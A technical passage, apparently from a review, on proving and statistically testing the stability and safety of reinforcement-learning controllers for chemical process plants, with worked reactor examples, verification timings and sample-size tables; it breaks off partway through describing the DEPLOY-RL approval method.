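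Near the operating point, the decrease in $V$ approaches zero, so tools that work with bounds fail there, as a grid of tests does. For the reactor without dead time, suppose the tool bounds the new and old values of $V$ separately over a box of deviations from $a$ to $b$. The new value is at most $0.49b^2$ and the old one is at least $a^2$, so the check succeeds if $0.7b < a$. Fifteen boxes are enough to cover the deviations from 0.01 to 2. Each further factor of ten towards zero requires six or seven more, and a box that touches zero always fails, however narrow it is.

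The usual remedy is to treat a small ball around the operating point separately. Inside the ball, the loop is close to its linear approximation. The engineer finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part and shows that the nonlinear remainder is too small to reverse the function's decrease. This requires a bound on how sharply the loop's equations curve. To connect this local proof to the one outside the ball, the engineer must also show that every trajectory entering the ball is already inside the region that the local proof covers.

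In one of their two examples, Hu and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.1, in scaled units, and calculate that the local proof would allow a radius of up to 0.83. In the other, they exclude a ball of radius 0.04 and calculate a limit of 0.062. However, they estimate the curvature by taking the largest value over many sampled states, which doesn't give a rigorous bound. Serry and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic for this step, which would give one. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build a quadratic term into $V$ and choose it so that the linear part of the loop makes $V$ fall, then derive a formula for the radius within which $V$ is guaranteed to fall.

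The region certified by the local proof can be tiny, but a tool can often enlarge it. On a power system with four state variables, Serry and colleagues raised the level of their quadratic function from 1.34 to 140.6 by checking the band between the two levels. In four dimensions, this multiplies the certified volume by about 11,000. They then used a neural network to extend the region further.

An engineer can also leave the ball around the operating point out of the proof and accept a weaker result. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) does this because its plants have persistent disturbances, which rule out exact convergence anyway. It proves that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the operating point and stays there.

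### From the model to the plant

All these proofs concern a model. To carry one over to the plant, the engineer needs a number $e$ such that the plant's next state is never further than $e$ from the model's. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $V$, the error can raise the next value of $V$ by at most $Le$. So $V$ also falls on the plant wherever

$$V(x) - V(F_{\text{model}}(x)) > L\,e$$

For the reactor with $e = 0.2$, this condition should reproduce the result for a disturbance of 0.2. It does so with $V = |x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and holds for deviations between 0.67 and 4, as before. With $V = x^2$, it holds only for deviations between 1.98 and 3.51, because the slope of $x^2$ reaches 10 between −5 and 5, so $V$ has to fall by more than 2. A poor result may therefore come from the choice of $V$ rather than from the model. Wei and colleagues reduce this shortfall by using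 the slope of $V$ at each state instead of a single constant, in a continuous-time version of the condition.

The decrease in $V$ tends to zero near the operating point, so with a constant error $e$ the proof always leaves out some neighbourhood of that point. Asymptotic stability carries over only if the error also shrinks. Near the reactor's operating point, $|x|$ falls by $0.3|x|$ at every step, so an error of at most $0.25|x|$ would be small enough.

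The VNN-COMP benchmark on the stability of a drone controller represents the drone's dynamics with another neural network. Suppose a tool proves that $V$ falls by at least 0.01 at every step outside a small central region, and that $V$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The proof would apply to a real drone only if the network predicted the drone's next state to within 0.005 everywhere the proof covers, which the tool does not check. The competition's older specification format could not express a property that uses the same network twice, as the Lyapunov condition does with $V$, so users had to merge everything into one large network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version released in 2026 removes this restriction.

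The bound $e$ is usually the weakest part of the argument. Comparing the model with plant records gives only the largest error in those records, and the error may be larger at states the plant has not visited. Wei and colleagues note that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound. If the bound holds with 95% confidence, so does the stability result. They leave finding the bound to others.

Hu and colleagues avoid a general error bound by assuming that they know which terms can appear in the plant's equations, such as $x_1$ or $x_1x_2$, but not their coefficients. Enough noise-free data determine the coefficients exactly. If the data contain bounded noise, the method requires $V$ to fall for every set of coefficients that fits the data.

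This assumption is hard to meet for a reactor, because reaction rates depend exponentially on temperature, with an activation energy inside the exponent. Unless the engineer already knows that energy, the list will not include the right term. The data are also hard to collect. In one example, Hu and colleagues drew 300 random combinations of state and action and used the exact rate of change at each. A plant operator would not allow such an experiment on a reactor that can run away.

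### What researchers proved in 2025 and 2026

Wei and colleagues give the clearest picture of computing times. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function for six simulated systems, using networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed in advance. This also limits how sharply the networks can curve, a limit that their branch-and-bound search uses. For each box, they calculate the slope of $V$ at the centre and allow only for the curvature, so halving the box's width cuts the error to a quarter. A simpler bound based on $V$ changing at its maximum rate all the way from the centre to the edge would only halve the error.

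The table gives the time taken to verify that $V$ decreases for the smallest networks tested. The paper's method and α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU, while dReal ran on a CPU.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 989 s, with 2 of 4 runs over an hour | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 3.8 s | Numerical failure | 1.9 s |
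| Third-order system | 3 | 107 s, with 3 of 4 runs over an hour | Numerical failure | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Over 4 hours | Numerical failure | 13 s |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | Over 6 hours | Numerical failure | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | Over 12 hours | Internal error | 9.5 hours |

The certified regions were also larger than those of older methods. For the pendulum, the verified invariant set covered 72% to 75% of the state space under study, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller with its quadratic function and 29% for an earlier neural method.

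The search program also reports success once it has located the smallest margin to within a tolerance δ, even if the lower bound on that margin is still slightly negative. Anyone reviewing such a proof should therefore check that $V$'s required rate of decrease is larger than δ everywhere outside the excluded ball. Otherwise $V$ might stay level or rise slightly at some states.

Serry and colleagues studied loops without a controller network. On two systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took 358 and 295 seconds to complete the proofs, while dReal took 402 and 3,491. On a power system with four state variables, α,β-CROWN completed the proof, but dReal had not finished after seven days.

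Hu and colleagues obtained dReal proofs for two systems with three variables. The first is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, which they stabilised from starting points between −1 and 1 in each variable. This region is small, since the uncontrolled motion ranges over tens of units. The second is an iron ball held 7 mm from a magnet, with a region extending 1.5 mm on either side of that position.

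LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, uses a language model to propose a Lyapunov or barrier function as an explicit formula, along with a control rule if the problem needs one. SMT solvers then have 30 seconds to check each condition. Any condition they don't settle goes to Lean, a proof assistant that uses a small trusted program to check every step of a proof. A language model writes the Lean proof and corrects it when Lean rejects a step.

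In one example the barrier function is $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, and the SMT solvers quickly confirmed three of its four conditions. The fourth contains a cosine and covers an unbounded region. One solver cannot handle the unbounded region, two cannot handle the cosine, and the last timed out. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

LLM2Cert solved 81 of 105 problems, compared with 57 using SMT solvers alone and 60 using Lean alone. The whole run took two and a half hours. Its proofs need neither a tolerance nor an excluded ball. However, the control rules in these problems are short formulas, and a Lean proof about a trained network with thousands of weights would be a very different task.

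### The cost of dimension

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has $10^4$ cells for two state variables and $10^{24}$ for twelve. At a billion cells per second, a computer would check the two-variable grid almost instantly but need about 30 million years for the twelve-variable grid.

Branch and bound does much better than a uniform grid because it splits only where it has to, but its worst case is still exponential. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of boxes grows at most like $(1/\delta)^n$ for $n$ state variables with simple bounds, and like $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$ with curvature bounds. With $\delta = 0.001$ and eight variables, these limits are $10^{24}$ and $10^{12}$ boxes, ignoring constant factors.

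Their measured times follow the same pattern. Six variables took 38 times as long as four, and eight took 68 times as long as six. If each further pair of variables also multiplied the time by 68, a system with twelve would take about five years. The systems differ in more than size, so this is only a rough guide, but by this estimate a direct proof for the 50 variables of Tennessee Eastman would take far too long with this method.

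Dead time and state estimators add variables to a process loop. If operators can change the setpoint, the proof has to cover every setpoint they may choose, which adds another dimension to the search.

Methods that don't divide the state space into boxes can avoid this growth. Korda's method searches for Lyapunov functions by solving an optimisation problem, and it handled 50 state variables. The algebra in a Lean proof doesn't need a grid either, and 25 of the problems in Cao and colleagues' collection have five or more variables. These methods depend on the equations having a helpful structure, which those of a large trained network may not have.

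### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Polynomial equations are much easier to verify. When Cao and colleagues rechecked their 81 successful certificates with SMT solvers alone, the solvers confirmed all 41 polynomial systems, in less than two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 non-polynomial systems. One shortcut is therefore to fit a polynomial to the trained agent and prove stability for the polynomial, as Mohiuddin and colleagues did in 2024. The proof extends to the agent only if the engineer can bound the difference between the agent and the polynomial.

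Suppose a network computes $u = -0.5x$ for the reactor but, as in the earlier defect, outputs zero when $x$ is between 1.7 and 2. A least-squares line through the origin, fitted between −2 and 2, gives about $u = -0.4x$. With this line as the controller, $x_{\text{next}} = 0.8x$, and $V = x^2$ falls by 36% at every step. This proves that the loop is stable with the line, but the real network still takes the reactor from 1.8 to over the limit.

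An engineer can detect the problem with the transfer condition by treating the fitting error as a model error. At $x = 1.8$, the line and the network differ by 0.72, but $|x|$ falls by only 0.36 under the line, so the condition fails.

A fitting error is easier to bound than an error in the plant model because the engineer has exact formulas for both the network and the polynomial. A network verifier can bound their difference over the whole region without plant data. If the proven difference is at most 0.2, the engineer can treat it as a disturbance of that size times the plant's response to the action, which is 1 for the reactor. For the defective network, the difference reaches 0.8 near a deviation of 2, where $|x|$ falls by only 0.4 under the line, so the proof does not transfer to this unsafe controller.

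## Limiting what the learner may change so that a proof applies

With the methods described so far, an engineer tries to prove something about a trained network, and the proof often fails or takes too long. The engineer can instead restrict the controller before training so that learning can only produce controllers that keep the loop stable. A single proof then covers all of them, regardless of the reward or how badly training goes.

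### A network with no unstable settings

Without cooling limits, a learner that adjusts only the gain in $u = -kx$ can't make the example reactor unstable if it has to stay within the stable range found earlier, 0.2 to 2.2. The same idea works for a neural network $N(x)$ of any size:

$$u = -\big(1.2 + 0.9\tanh N(x)\big)\,x$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the gain stays between 0.3 and 2.1. Substituting the rule into the plant equation gives $x_{\text{next}} = -0.9\tanh(N(x))\,x$, so the deviation shrinks by at least 10% at every step, whatever the network's weights are. The proof also holds while the network is learning, because $V = x^2$ decreases whichever version of the network is running. With the cooling limits restored, the same is true for deviations below 5.

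The gain range stops 0.1 short of the stability limit at each end, which leaves room for model error. The loop stays stable as long as the true heating factor is between 1.1 and 1.3.

This restriction reduces performance only a little, because the fastest rule, $u = -1.2x$, is still available and removes a deviation in one step. It also excludes the weak control that heavy discounting produced earlier. Training with $\gamma = 0.5$ and expensive cooling would push the gain towards 0.144, but the restriction keeps it at 0.3 or above. The main drawback is that the action is always zero at $x = 0$, so this controller can't remove the offset that a lasting disturbance causes.

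### Learning PID gains

The safe range was easy to find because the reactor has one state variable and a known equation. A PID controller has three gains, and which combinations are stable depends on the plant. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2022), in *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning*, consider the set of stable combinations too hard to write down in most cases. They add a supervisor and let the agent try any gains within wide ranges.

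Before training, they run a stable baseline PID controller through a test and record its total squared error. Each training episode then repeats the test with new gains. As soon as the running error exceeds the baseline's total, the software switches to the baseline for the rest of the episode. The episode's poor score steers the agent away from such gains.

They tested the method on a simulated process that starts to respond ten seconds after each control action, passes through two lags of five seconds each, and settles at 0.3 times the action. Early in training the agent tried many unstable gains, but with the supervisor the output settled even in the worst episode. Without the supervisor, the output oscillated in the worst episode. The agent found good gains with or without the supervisor within 2,000 episodes of 200 seconds each, which would take more than four days of continuous testing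 on a real process. The final gains tracked the setpoint more closely than those from three standard tuning formulas.

Lakhani and colleagues report that all "implemented" gains were stable, where "implemented" means in use at the end of an episode. Unstable gains ran until the supervisor intervened, so the method depends on switching back to the baseline in time. The stability proof assumes that the baseline can recover from whatever state the process has reached by then, and it leaves out the dead time and the PID controller's accumulated error.

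The reactor with cooling limits shows how the first assumption can fail. Suppose the baseline is $u = -0.5x$ and the initial deviation is 4. The baseline's total squared error from there is about 77. If the agent tries a gain of 0.1 instead, the deviation rises to 4.4, 4.84 and 5.32, and the running total passes 77 only when the deviation reaches 5.32. Full cooling cannot bring the reactor back once the deviation is above 5.

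The baseline also has to stay stable when the plant changes. In another test, the process gain rose slowly from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent adapted, but a frequency-response calculation with the published settings shows that the baseline loop becomes unstable before the gain reaches 0.4. By the end of the test, the supervisor would have been switching to an unstable controller.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) tuned a PID controller on a real water tank in a Honeywell laboratory, without training in a simulator. The PID controller is the policy, and its only trainable parameters are the three gains and a term that stops the integral from building up when the pump reaches its limit. Only the critic is a deep network, and it runs on a separate computer, so an existing plant controller would just need to receive new gains.

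In three runs from different starting conditions, the controller reached its best performance in less than 40 minutes. On average, its accumulated tracking error was 18% lower than with a standard tuning formula and 27% lower than with Honeywell's automatic tuner, which takes about 10 minutes.

The software kept the gains positive and could switch to settings known to be stable if tracking became too poor. Positive gains alone do not guarantee stability, since the reactor is unstable at gains of both 0.1 and 3. But the result is a PID controller, so an engineer can check it with ordinary methods. Lawrence and colleagues used a simple model fitted to the rig to calculate the controller's peak sensitivity, a standard measure in which lower values mean a larger margin before instability. The average was 1.32, compared with 1.25 for the formula and 1.41 for the automatic tuner.

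### Stable settings can combine into an unstable loop

Changing the settings during operation can make the system unstable even if every setting is stable on its own. In the earlier switching example, alternating between two stable controllers multiplied a deviation by 4 every two steps.

The same thing can happen while an agent tunes a single gain. With one step of dead time and no cooling limits, the reactor follows

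$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

and is stable for any fixed $k$ between 0.2 and 1. But if the agent repeatedly uses 0.95 for three steps and then 0.25 for one, the deviation eventually grows by about 4.5% in every four-step cycle.

A common Lyapunov function, which decreases under every permitted setting, rules this out. The previous section proved stability for $k = 0.5$ with $V = x^2 + 2.4xy + 2y^2$, where $y$ is the cooling move already on its way. The same function decreases at every step for any gain from 0.21 to 0.63, so the loop stays stable even if a network chooses a new gain from this range at every step. The restriction excludes the stable gains above 0.63, but the range includes 0.36, the gain at which the loop settles fastest.

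If no common Lyapunov function is available, the engineer can limit how often the settings change. Suppose each setting has its own Lyapunov function that falls by at least 10% per step, and at any given state no function is more than ten times as large as another. Changing the setting then raises the relevant value by at most a factor of ten, and 22 steps reduce it by more than that, so the loop stays stable if the software holds each setting for at least 22 steps. This slows learning. Lakhani and colleagues keep the agent's gains fixed during an episode partly because fast switching could destabilise the loop.

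### Learning the response to disturbances

A PID controller is only one kind of stabilising controller. The Youla-Kučera parameterisation, which dates from the late 1970s, describes all the linear controllers that stabilise a known linear plant. Suppose the plant $P$ is stable on its own and its output is $y = Pu + d$, where $d$ is the effect of disturbances. The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, gives it the same actions, and subtracts the predicted output from the measured one. If the model is exact, this leaves

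$$y - Pu = d$$

which no longer depends on the controller's actions. A learned part $Q$ then calculates the action from the setpoint $r$ and this remainder:

$$u = Q(r - d), \qquad y = PQ\,r + (1 - PQ)\,d$$

The actions no longer affect the signal that $Q$ receives, so the loop is stable whenever $Q$ is stable. (This $Q$ has nothing to do with the Q-function, a common name for what the critic estimates.)

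The argument also works in the other direction. Take any linear controller $u = K(r - y)$ that stabilises the plant. Substituting $y = Pu + d$ and solving for $u$ gives

$$u = \frac{K}{1+PK}\,(r-d)$$

so this controller corresponds to $Q = K/(1+PK)$, which is stable because the closed loop is. Solving for $K$ gives $K = Q/(1-PQ)$, which is the same controller written with an internal model. A search over all stable $Q$ therefore leaves out no stabilising linear controller, so with an exact model of a linear plant the restriction costs no performance.

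The reactor is not stable on its own, so it first needs a known stabilising rule. With $u = -0.5x + v$ and no cooling limits, the learner adjusts only $v$. The plant, its model and the difference $e$ between them follow

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x + v + w, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{next}} = 0.7\hat{x} + v, \qquad e_{\text{next}} = 0.7e + w$$

The last equation does not contain $v$, so the learner can use $v = -qe$ with any number $q$ without making the loop unstable. A suitable $q$ also removes the offset. With a lasting disturbance of 0.3, $e$ settles at 1, so $q = 0.3$ gives $v = -0.3$, which cancels the disturbance.

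The guarantee covers stability but not safety limits. The choice $q = 100$ is also stable, but from a deviation of 1, with the model starting at zero, the first action sends the reactor to −99.3. If the plant is stable on its own, limits on the action do no harm as long as the model receives the same clipped action as the plant. On the reactor, these limits can prevent the stabilising rule from working.

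A useful $Q$ usually has an internal state, and training must not be able to make $Q$ unstable. In *Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2023) build linear versions of $Q$ from a matrix factorisation that can only produce stable systems, and nonlinear versions from a neural network. In *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control*, Loewen, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the network to propose the next internal state, and a further calculation scales that state down if a built-in Lyapunov function has not fallen enough. They report that on a two-tank level control problem, the loop stayed stable during and after training, with no loss of performance.

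*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses a type of recurrent network for which every choice of weights makes the closed loop contracting, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network without constraints. The switching problem can still return inside $Q$ if the internal dynamics of $Q$ change while the plant is running.

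### When the internal model is wrong

If the real plant is $P + \Delta$, subtracting the model's prediction leaves $d + \Delta u$. The action now feeds back through the model error and $Q$. According to the small-gain theorem, the loop is still stable if

$$(\text{gain of }\Delta)\times(\text{gain of }Q) < 1$$

where the gain is the largest factor by which a block can amplify a signal. If the model error has a gain of 0.5, the learned part needs a gain below 2.

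Suppose the reactor's heating factor is really 1.3 instead of 1.2. A constant $v$ of 1 then moves the plant to a deviation of 5 and the model to 3.33. The difference, 1.67, is the gain of the error, so the theorem allows any $q$ between −0.6 and 0.6. The exact stability range is −0.6 to 4.4. The theorem is stricter because it uses only the size of the error, not its direction. A learner that respects the bound may have to exclude good controllers, and it excludes more as the possible model error grows.

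The engineer still has to bound the model error, even when recorded inputs and outputs replace the plant equations. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues build the internal model from such data. They use the fact that, if the recorded inputs varied enough, any short trajectory of a linear plant is a weighted sum of recorded ones. This is exact only without noise, and their paper separately analyses how noise affects the model's stability.

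Nonlinear plants are harder. According to *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable nonlinear Youla dynamics* (2026), existing nonlinear versions need either a plant that is stable on its own or prior knowledge such as a controller that stabilises it from every state. Engineers rarely have such a controller, and none exists for the reactor with cooling limits. The paper's method instead starts from a linear controller designed near the operating point and adds a learnable nonlinear part. The guarantee is local, so the engineer must still find out how far from the operating point it holds.

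### Starting from an existing controller

Some methods start from a controller with known properties and then let training change it. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (Braniff and Tian, 2025) starts from explicit MPC, which solves the MPC problem in advance for every state. With a linear model and linear constraints, the solution is a list of regions with one linear rule in each. A Y-wise affine network reproduces this list exactly. Unlike PID tuning, the approach can coordinate several measurements and actuators in one control law.

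Each region also gets a small trainable network that initially outputs zero, because its first layer consists of pairs of units whose contributions cancel. The first training update breaks this symmetry, so the network can then learn nonlinear corrections. The critic starts from the exact formula for a linear plant. Because the controller starts out reasonable, the algorithm leaves out the random exploratory actions that standard training needs.

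The starting controller has MPC's stability guarantee, but only for the linear model. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, it did well in eight of ten test episodes. In the other two, its cost was about 1,350, not far below the 1,600 of an untrained network. After 50 training episodes, the cost in those two had fallen to about 127.

The second test used a simulated reactor that operates 5 K below a safety limit of 480 K. Training lowered the average cost from 94.3 to 92.2, although four of the ten test episodes became slightly worse. The controller never exceeded the limit during training, while a standard algorithm exceeded it once in one run and nine times in another. The controllers trained with the standard algorithm still had average costs above 600 after 50 episodes, but that is very little training for a network that starts with random weights.

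According to Braniff and Tian, the expectation that training won't make the controller worse is heuristic. Small updates make a sudden deterioration less likely, but nothing limits how far many updates can move the controller. An engineer could recover part of a guarantee by clipping the learned correction. On the example reactor, a correction of at most 0.2 has the same effect as a disturbance of that size, so the earlier Lyapunov calculation applies. It shows that the controller brings the reactor from any deviation below 4 to within about 0.67 of its target. But clipping also means that the learner can improve the original controller only slightly.

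Lin and colleagues use iterative learning control as a guide for batch processes. This method uses the errors in one batch to correct the control actions in the next. The network first learns offline to imitate the guide, without touching the plant. During the following 1,000 batches, the applied action is a weighted average of the two:

$$u = \theta\,u_{\text{guide}} + (1-\theta)\,u_{\text{network}}, \qquad \theta = \left(1 - e^{-1.1\,|u_{\text{network}} - u_{\text{guide}}|}\right)\frac{1000-k}{1000}$$

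where $k$ is the batch number. In their simulated reactor, the action is a cooling water flow between 0 and 10 litres per second. In the first batch the formula limits the network's influence strictly: the applied flow can't differ from the guide's by more than about 0.33 litres per second, because the guide's weight rises as the two disagree. Halfway through, the difference can reach 5 litres per second. After the last batch the network has full control, even if it still disagrees with the guide.

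In the simulation, the guided controller performed well from the first online batch, and an unguided one never caught up with it. Lin and colleagues attribute stability and convergence guarantees to the guide, but prove neither for the network that finally runs alone. Keeping the early limit permanently would allow a stronger argument, because the network's contribution could be treated as a bounded disturbance, but the controller would then stay close to the guide's performance. Training is also slow, since 1,000 batches at one hour each take about six weeks of continuous production.

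### Rewarding stability during training

Other methods leave the network unrestricted and penalise it for unstable behaviour. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, train a candidate Lyapunov function alongside the policy. They penalise the policy whenever the candidate's value does not fall by at least a set amount between two consecutive states in the training data.

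On a simulated pendulum, this method earned the highest reward of the five compared and needed the fewest training steps. The candidate rose at fewer states than with two other Lyapunov-based methods, but it still rose at some after training. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that the work "currently lacks theoretical support".

They suggest that a penalty of zero would indicate a valid Lyapunov function. But the penalty is an average over sampled states, so it can be zero or nearly zero for an unsafe controller. For example, with $V = x^2$, the defective reactor network that outputs zero between deviations of 1.7 and 2 makes $V$ rise by about 1.5 on average in that range. If only one in a thousand training states falls there, the average penalty is about 0.0015, which is easy to mistake for residual training error.

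Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto instead build the Lyapunov condition into the controller's structure, so that every action it can choose satisfies the condition. They can therefore prove that the system reaches its target, while reinforcement learning reduces the cost of getting there. However, the designer needs a suitable Lyapunov function before training begins, and the learner can't use any action that violates the condition, even if that action would lower the total cost. A penalty avoids these drawbacks and may make a network easier to certify, but the engineer still has to verify the finished controller.

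## Statistical evidence from simulated tests

Enough successful random runs of a plant simulator can support a claim such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 run in 1,000 exceeds the limit", even if the engineer cannot analyse the simulator's equations. This is weaker than a proof because it allows rare failures, but the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. The Tennessee Eastman process therefore needs no more runs than the one-variable reactor for the same claim.

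### Deciding what to count

Before the first run, the engineer has to fix a test distribution, a failure event and a confidence level.

The result can depend entirely on the test distribution, which is the rule for drawing each run's starting state, disturbances and equipment faults. The defective reactor network from earlier outputs zero when the deviation is between 1.7 and 2. If the starting deviation is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, 7.5% of the runs start in the defective range and exceed the limit. If all runs start between −1 and 1 and there are no disturbances, even a million tests would not reveal the defect.

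Simulated tests should reflect how often each operating condition occurs in the real plant. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls these frequencies the operational profile and requires each case to be as likely in testing as in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates how the mix of tests affects the result with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match this ratio. A process engineer similarly needs to know how often feed changes, start-ups and steady production occur.

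The engineer must define failure so that each run either passes or fails, for example as "the deviation exceeds 2 at any of the first 100 steps". The engineer should count runs rather than steps, because successive steps depend on each other. Once a loop has settled, each further step repeats almost the same test.

Recording how each run failed also helps. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that a log that doesn't distinguish between these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. In a reactor log, the engineer would record overheating and overcooling separately.

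### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run. The probability that $n$ independent runs all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, this is 4.8%. If 59 runs succeed, then either the failure probability is below 5% or something has happened that had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians express this by saying that the failure probability is below 5% with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of runs without a failure that other claims require:

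| Failure probability below | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95% column follows the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure probability after $n$ runs without a failure. The 3 comes from $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$.

For a plant that runs continuously, a failure rate per hour is more natural. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, then after $T$ hours without a failure the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/T$. To support HSE's figure of one failure in 100,000 hours, the engineer needs 300,000 simulated hours, or 34 years, without a failure. This takes 12.5 days on one processor if the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant. Disturbances and start-ups must occur as often in the simulation as in the real plant, because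 running at the setpoint tests the controller very little.

Safety engineers used this arithmetic long before DRL. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, recommends statistical testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the target was one failure in 10,000 demands. The paper puts the number of tests needed for 99% confidence between 10,000 and 100,000, which is consistent with the 46,050 in the table.

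A test with a few failures can still support a claim, but it needs more runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses for language models, gives the highest failure probability compatible with the result. To show a failure probability below 5% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 93 runs if one fails and 124 if two fail.

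The engineer has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans 59 runs and accepts the controller if none fail, but after a single failure adds 34 runs and accepts if all of those succeed. A controller that fails 5% of the time then has a 7.5% chance of being accepted, although the team believes this chance is at most 5%.

Retraining after a failed test causes a larger error. If a team tries up to ten versions that each fail in 5% of runs, the chance that at least one passes the 59-run test is 39%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the related problem that developers may have tuned a system specifically to pass. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of wrongly passing among the ten attempts, which raises the number of runs from 59 to 104 per version. Each version also needs newly drawn runs, because a network trained on the old ones may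 have learned to handle only those.

A controller can also have an acceptable average failure rate but always fail under a particular condition. If the feed changes in 2% of runs and the controller fails in all of those runs and no others, its overall failure probability is 2%. The claim of "below 5%" is true, but an operator who changes the feed can expect a failure. The engineer can avoid this problem by running a separate set of 59 tests in which the feed changes.

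### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find a rare failure. If one run in 10,000 fails, an engineer needs 10,000 runs on average to see a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

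A program can use optimisation to find a failure. It scores each run by how close the run came to a violation, for example the smallest distance between the temperature and its limit. It then changes the disturbances to reduce that distance until a run crosses the limit.

A search for failures may find one that is very improbable. Under $u = -0.5x$, the reactor follows $x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x + w$. Starting from zero, a single disturbance of 2.01 takes it over the limit. So do four smaller disturbances in a row: 0.38, 0.53, 0.76 and 1.09. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, this sequence is about 300 times as likely as three steps with no disturbance followed by the single large one. It is also more useful to an engineer, who might recognise it as a gradually warming feed.

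Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures by including the probability of the disturbances in the score. In one common form, a second reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and earns a reward for causing a plausible failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that these searches tend to converge on one failure and miss the others.

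The engineer can't estimate the failure probability from a search's runs, because the search concentrates on dangerous starting states. On the defective reactor network, a search might place 150 of its 200 starting states between 1.7 and 2. Then 75% of its runs would fail, ten times the true share under the uniform distribution.

The bias can also go the other way. A search that begins on the cold side of the reactor may settle at a starting deviation of −2, where the run touches the limit but does not cross it. Any small change to the starting state increases the distance from the limit, so the search stays there. Its 3,000 runs without a failure are almost all the same test, so the rule of three does not apply.

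Importance sampling corrects for the bias in deliberately biased runs. Suppose a program starts half of its runs between 1.7 and 2, where only 7.5% of real runs start. Each of those runs then counts as 0.075/0.5 = 0.15 of a run. If 100 of the 200 runs start there and all fail, while the rest pass, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.15/200 = 7.5%, which is correct. But the engineer must know the probability with which the program chose each run, and an ordinary optimiser doesn't provide it. Without that probability, the engineer should use the search results to improve the controller and draw new runs for the estimate.

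### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a search with separate random tests to decide whether a trained policy may control a plant. The method approves or rejects each policy, or abstains. Jang, Baek and colleagues tested it on a papermaking simulator and on Tennessee Eastman.

The first stage searches for the test conditions at which the policy begins to fail. In papermaking, the conditions are the amount of sensor noise, delay and drift. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the policy's score under conditions $c$ that the program has not yet tried. The program then simulates the conditions with the highest value of

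$$a(c) = -|\mu(c) - 0.8| + 2\,\sigma(c) + \gamma\,w(c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted score, 0.8 is the pass mark, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and the weight $w$ is high for conditions that are common in operation. The formula favours conditions where the predicted score is near the pass mark, the model is uncertain, and the result matters in practice. But $\gamma$ grows from 0.5 towards 2 during the search and $w$ can reach 5, so the last term can add almost 10, while the other two terms together vary by only about 3 after scaling. Late in the search, the program may therefore choose common conditions even when the policy's result there is no longer in doubt.

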